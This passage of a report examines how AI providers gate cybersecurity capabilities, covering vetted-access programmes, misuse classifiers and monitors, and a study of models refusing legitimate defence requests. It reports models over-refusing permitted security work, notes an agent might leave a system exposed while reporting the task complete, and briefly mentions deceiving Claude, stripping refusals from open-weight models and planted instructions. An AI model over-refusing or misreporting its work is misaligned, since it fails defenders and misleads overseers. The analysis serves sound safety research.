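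OpenAI also runs a monitor that looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself, and it can mistakenly stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the user may be able to review the paused action and continue. Through the API, which automated tools normally use, the task stops. An automated SOC tool could therefore halt halfway through an investigation at night, when nobody is there to restart it.

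### Vetted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted users, in February 2026. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer legitimate security requests than the standard model, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* explains. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them.

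According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, individuals could join the program by verifying their identity, and companies could apply for a whole team. People who gave more proof that they were defenders could get further access. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Vetted users still may not use the models to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

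By August, OpenAI's Daybreak programme had two levels of access, Blue and Red, and had added GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved users, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a stronger model, introduced in November, that the company trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope a researcher sets. At first, only a small number of approved customers could use it, according to Shao's (2026) *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

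In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology and security companies instead of releasing it publicly. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners, and describes the purpose as giving defenders of critical software a head start.

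A third-party summary of the model's system card, also titled *Project Glasswing*, explains that classifiers monitored these partners for misuse but did not block their exchanges. This spares the partners false refusals by the classifiers, but Anthropic may discover misuse only after the model has answered. That risk is easier to justify for a few large companies under contract than for thousands of individuals.

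The two companies' approaches have since become more alike. Anthropic announced plans to expand its Cyber Verification Program, which would give many more organisations these capabilities for specific defensive tasks, while OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to a few customers at launch. Both companies have initially given their stronger models to smaller groups.

### Anthropic's pause in general releases

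Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether attackers can misuse an AI system depends on what safeguards its developers build and how they test them. His essay describes a case in which Anthropic judged its own safeguards inadequate. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

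This pause is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model, although Johnson's article conflates the two. Rojas (2026) explains in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic postponed the training by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. Neither decision took any existing Claude model away from customers.

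The pause made release depend on the quality of the filters as well as the model's capabilities. Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep quiet about weak filters, which makes the admission more believable. But Amodei was also arguing for laws that would slow the whole industry. The statement Johnson quotes contains no error rates, so outsiders can't tell from it how much misuse the filters missed, or whether Anthropic could have caught more of it by blocking more legitimate work.

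OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. A useful evaluation of the safeguards would measure missed attacks and false refusals together, since a provider can easily improve one figure by letting the other get worse.

### False refusals in a defence competition

Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark (2024) used synthetic prompts to measure false refusals in security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used real prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams there defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The study covers 2,390 single-turn conversations with three models from 2024.

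Software searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals. It counted outright refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and generic guidance that left out usable detail. By this broad definition, the models refused 12.2% of requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The rates varied even more between tasks than between models.

| Task | Requests refused |
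|---|---|
| System hardening (changing settings to make an attack harder) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

A SOC that used these models only to read logs would hardly have noticed the problem, but a team using them to secure a server during an attack would have run into it constantly.

Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. Campbell and colleagues conclude that vocabulary drives refusals, but the overall rate of 12.2% implies that only about one request in twenty contained such a word, and that nearly nine in ten refusals concerned requests without any. The researchers also found that a program could predict refusals much better from a request's general meaning than from these words and claims of permission. The models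 seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones in substance, so defenders could not have avoided most refusals by choosing different words.

Telling the model that the work was authorised didn't help either. When students mentioned that they were on the defending team or in an authorised competition, the refusal rate was 21.8%, compared with 11.6% otherwise. This could be because students explained themselves more often when the request was sensitive. To test this, the researchers removed the claims of permission from the same requests, and the rate fell to 13.7%. However, the paper describes rewording the refused requests. If the researchers reran only those, the rate could not have risen, and it might have fallen even without the rewording, because a model sometimes answers a request it refused the first time.

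The 50% refusal rate for requests with both a sensitive word and a claim of permission appears to rest on about ten requests, so the evidence supports only the conclusion that claiming permission did not reliably help. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too. The espionage campaign shows why that distrust is reasonable. A provider can tell true claims of permission from false ones only with proof from outside the conversation, such as a vetted account.

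Refusals may do more harm in automated tools than when a person is using the model. A student can rephrase a question or do the job by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might leave a system exposed and still report the task as complete, though they didn't test agents. The models they tested are well behind current ones, and providers have since changed both their training and their filters, so the refusal rates can't be applied to GPT-6 Astra or current Claude models. The ranking of tasks by refusal rate may hold for longer than the rates themselves, because malware analysis will always be more similar to malware writing than log analysis is.

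Even a filter with a low error rate can block more defenders than attackers. If 1,000 of 100,000 security requests come from attackers, a filter that blocks 90% of those and 2% of the legitimate ones would block 900 harmful requests and 1,980 legitimate ones. The filter could still be worthwhile, because helping with one serious attack may do far more damage than delaying many analysts. But that depends on the task, since answering some of the blocked requests would have helped an attacker very little.

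### Judging requests by their technical content

Campbell and colleagues want safeguards to analyse a user's intent over a longer stretch of conversation. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging requests by their technical substance instead. They argue that broad topic bans lead to inconsistent decisions, restrict defenders too much, and fail when an attacker disguises a request or splits it up.

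Their framework has five criteria: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm that attack could do, how technically complex the request is, how much the answer would help defence, and how often legitimate users need it. A question about how to close unused services on a server would do well, because the answer helps defenders a great deal and attackers very little. A request for a complete, working attack on a flaw that nobody has fixed would do badly, even if the user gave a convincing explanation.

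Content seems the better basis for judging everyday requests, because an attacker can lie about intent but can't easily change what the answer is useful for. Judging by content would also address the worst result in the competition study, the refusal of 44% of requests for help with hardening, which hurts defenders a lot and denies attackers almost nothing. In the hardest cases, such as a request for a reproducible test for a new vulnerability, the answer has great value to both sides, so the provider still has to know who is asking. An attacker can also split the work into small parts, each of which may pass unless the provider applies the criteria to all of them together.

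### Whether restriction gives defenders an advantage

Anthropic justified restricting Mythos Preview as a way to give developers time to prepare before similar capabilities spread, which it didn't expect to prevent. Willison (2026) quotes its statement that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, attackers could have begun searching for the same flaws on the same day as the developers who had to repair them.

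How much that time helps defenders depends on whether repairs reach users before attackers get a comparable model. If developers need three months to repair the flaws and customers take another three to install the patches, a four-month lead would leave many customers exposed. Anthropic's count of vulnerabilities found doesn't show how many of them developers repaired in time.

The main objection to restricting access is that it favours organisations that are already strong. The Glasswing partners make software that small companies use, so their repairs protect many people who never get access to the model. But no partner will examine a small company's own code, settings or incidents. OpenAI has responded by letting individuals apply and subsidising the cost, and its *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Credits don't help someone who fails the checks, though, and a school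 technician who handles security among other duties may find it harder than a full-time researcher to document a professional need.

Critics also doubt that restriction stops attackers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, without a provider's filters, monitoring or identity checks, and its developer can't recall the copies. Campbell and colleagues note that attackers can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses. They conclude that refusals burden defenders, who use the restricted products, more than attackers. The NCSC has already seen attackers use open-weight models. OpenAI expected capable models, including open-weight ones, to become widely available, and gave this as a reason to equip defenders first.

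However, attackers who switch to an open-weight model may have to accept a weaker one, and even a modest difference in capability can matter a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's hardest range, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in every completed run. In 2025, the espionage group deceived Claude although it could have downloaded a model and removed its refusals. This is only one case, but it suggests that access to a leading model was worth the extra effort. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, restricting access loses this advantage and would mostly affect people who follow the rules.

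Defenders can use open-weight models too, which weakens the claim that refusals leave them without help. Llama refused about a third as many requests as Claude in the competition study, and the university SOC's Companion ran mostly on an open-weight model. But the open-weight models that Kurakin and colleagues tested were far easier to manipulate with planted instructions than Gemini 4 Argon. A team that switches to an open-weight model to avoid refusals may therefore get a tool that attackers can mislead more easily, which makes it a bad choice for reading hostile text.

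The case for restricting access is strongest for the newest models and for work that would give an attacker a finished weapon, provided defenders use the delay to make repairs. It is weak for tasks such as hardening, where ordinary users need help quickly and attackers gain little. Small teams can reduce their risk by applying for vetted access before they need it, since there may be no time to complete an identity check during an intrusion. They can also test their tools in advance on the kinds of request an incident would involve.
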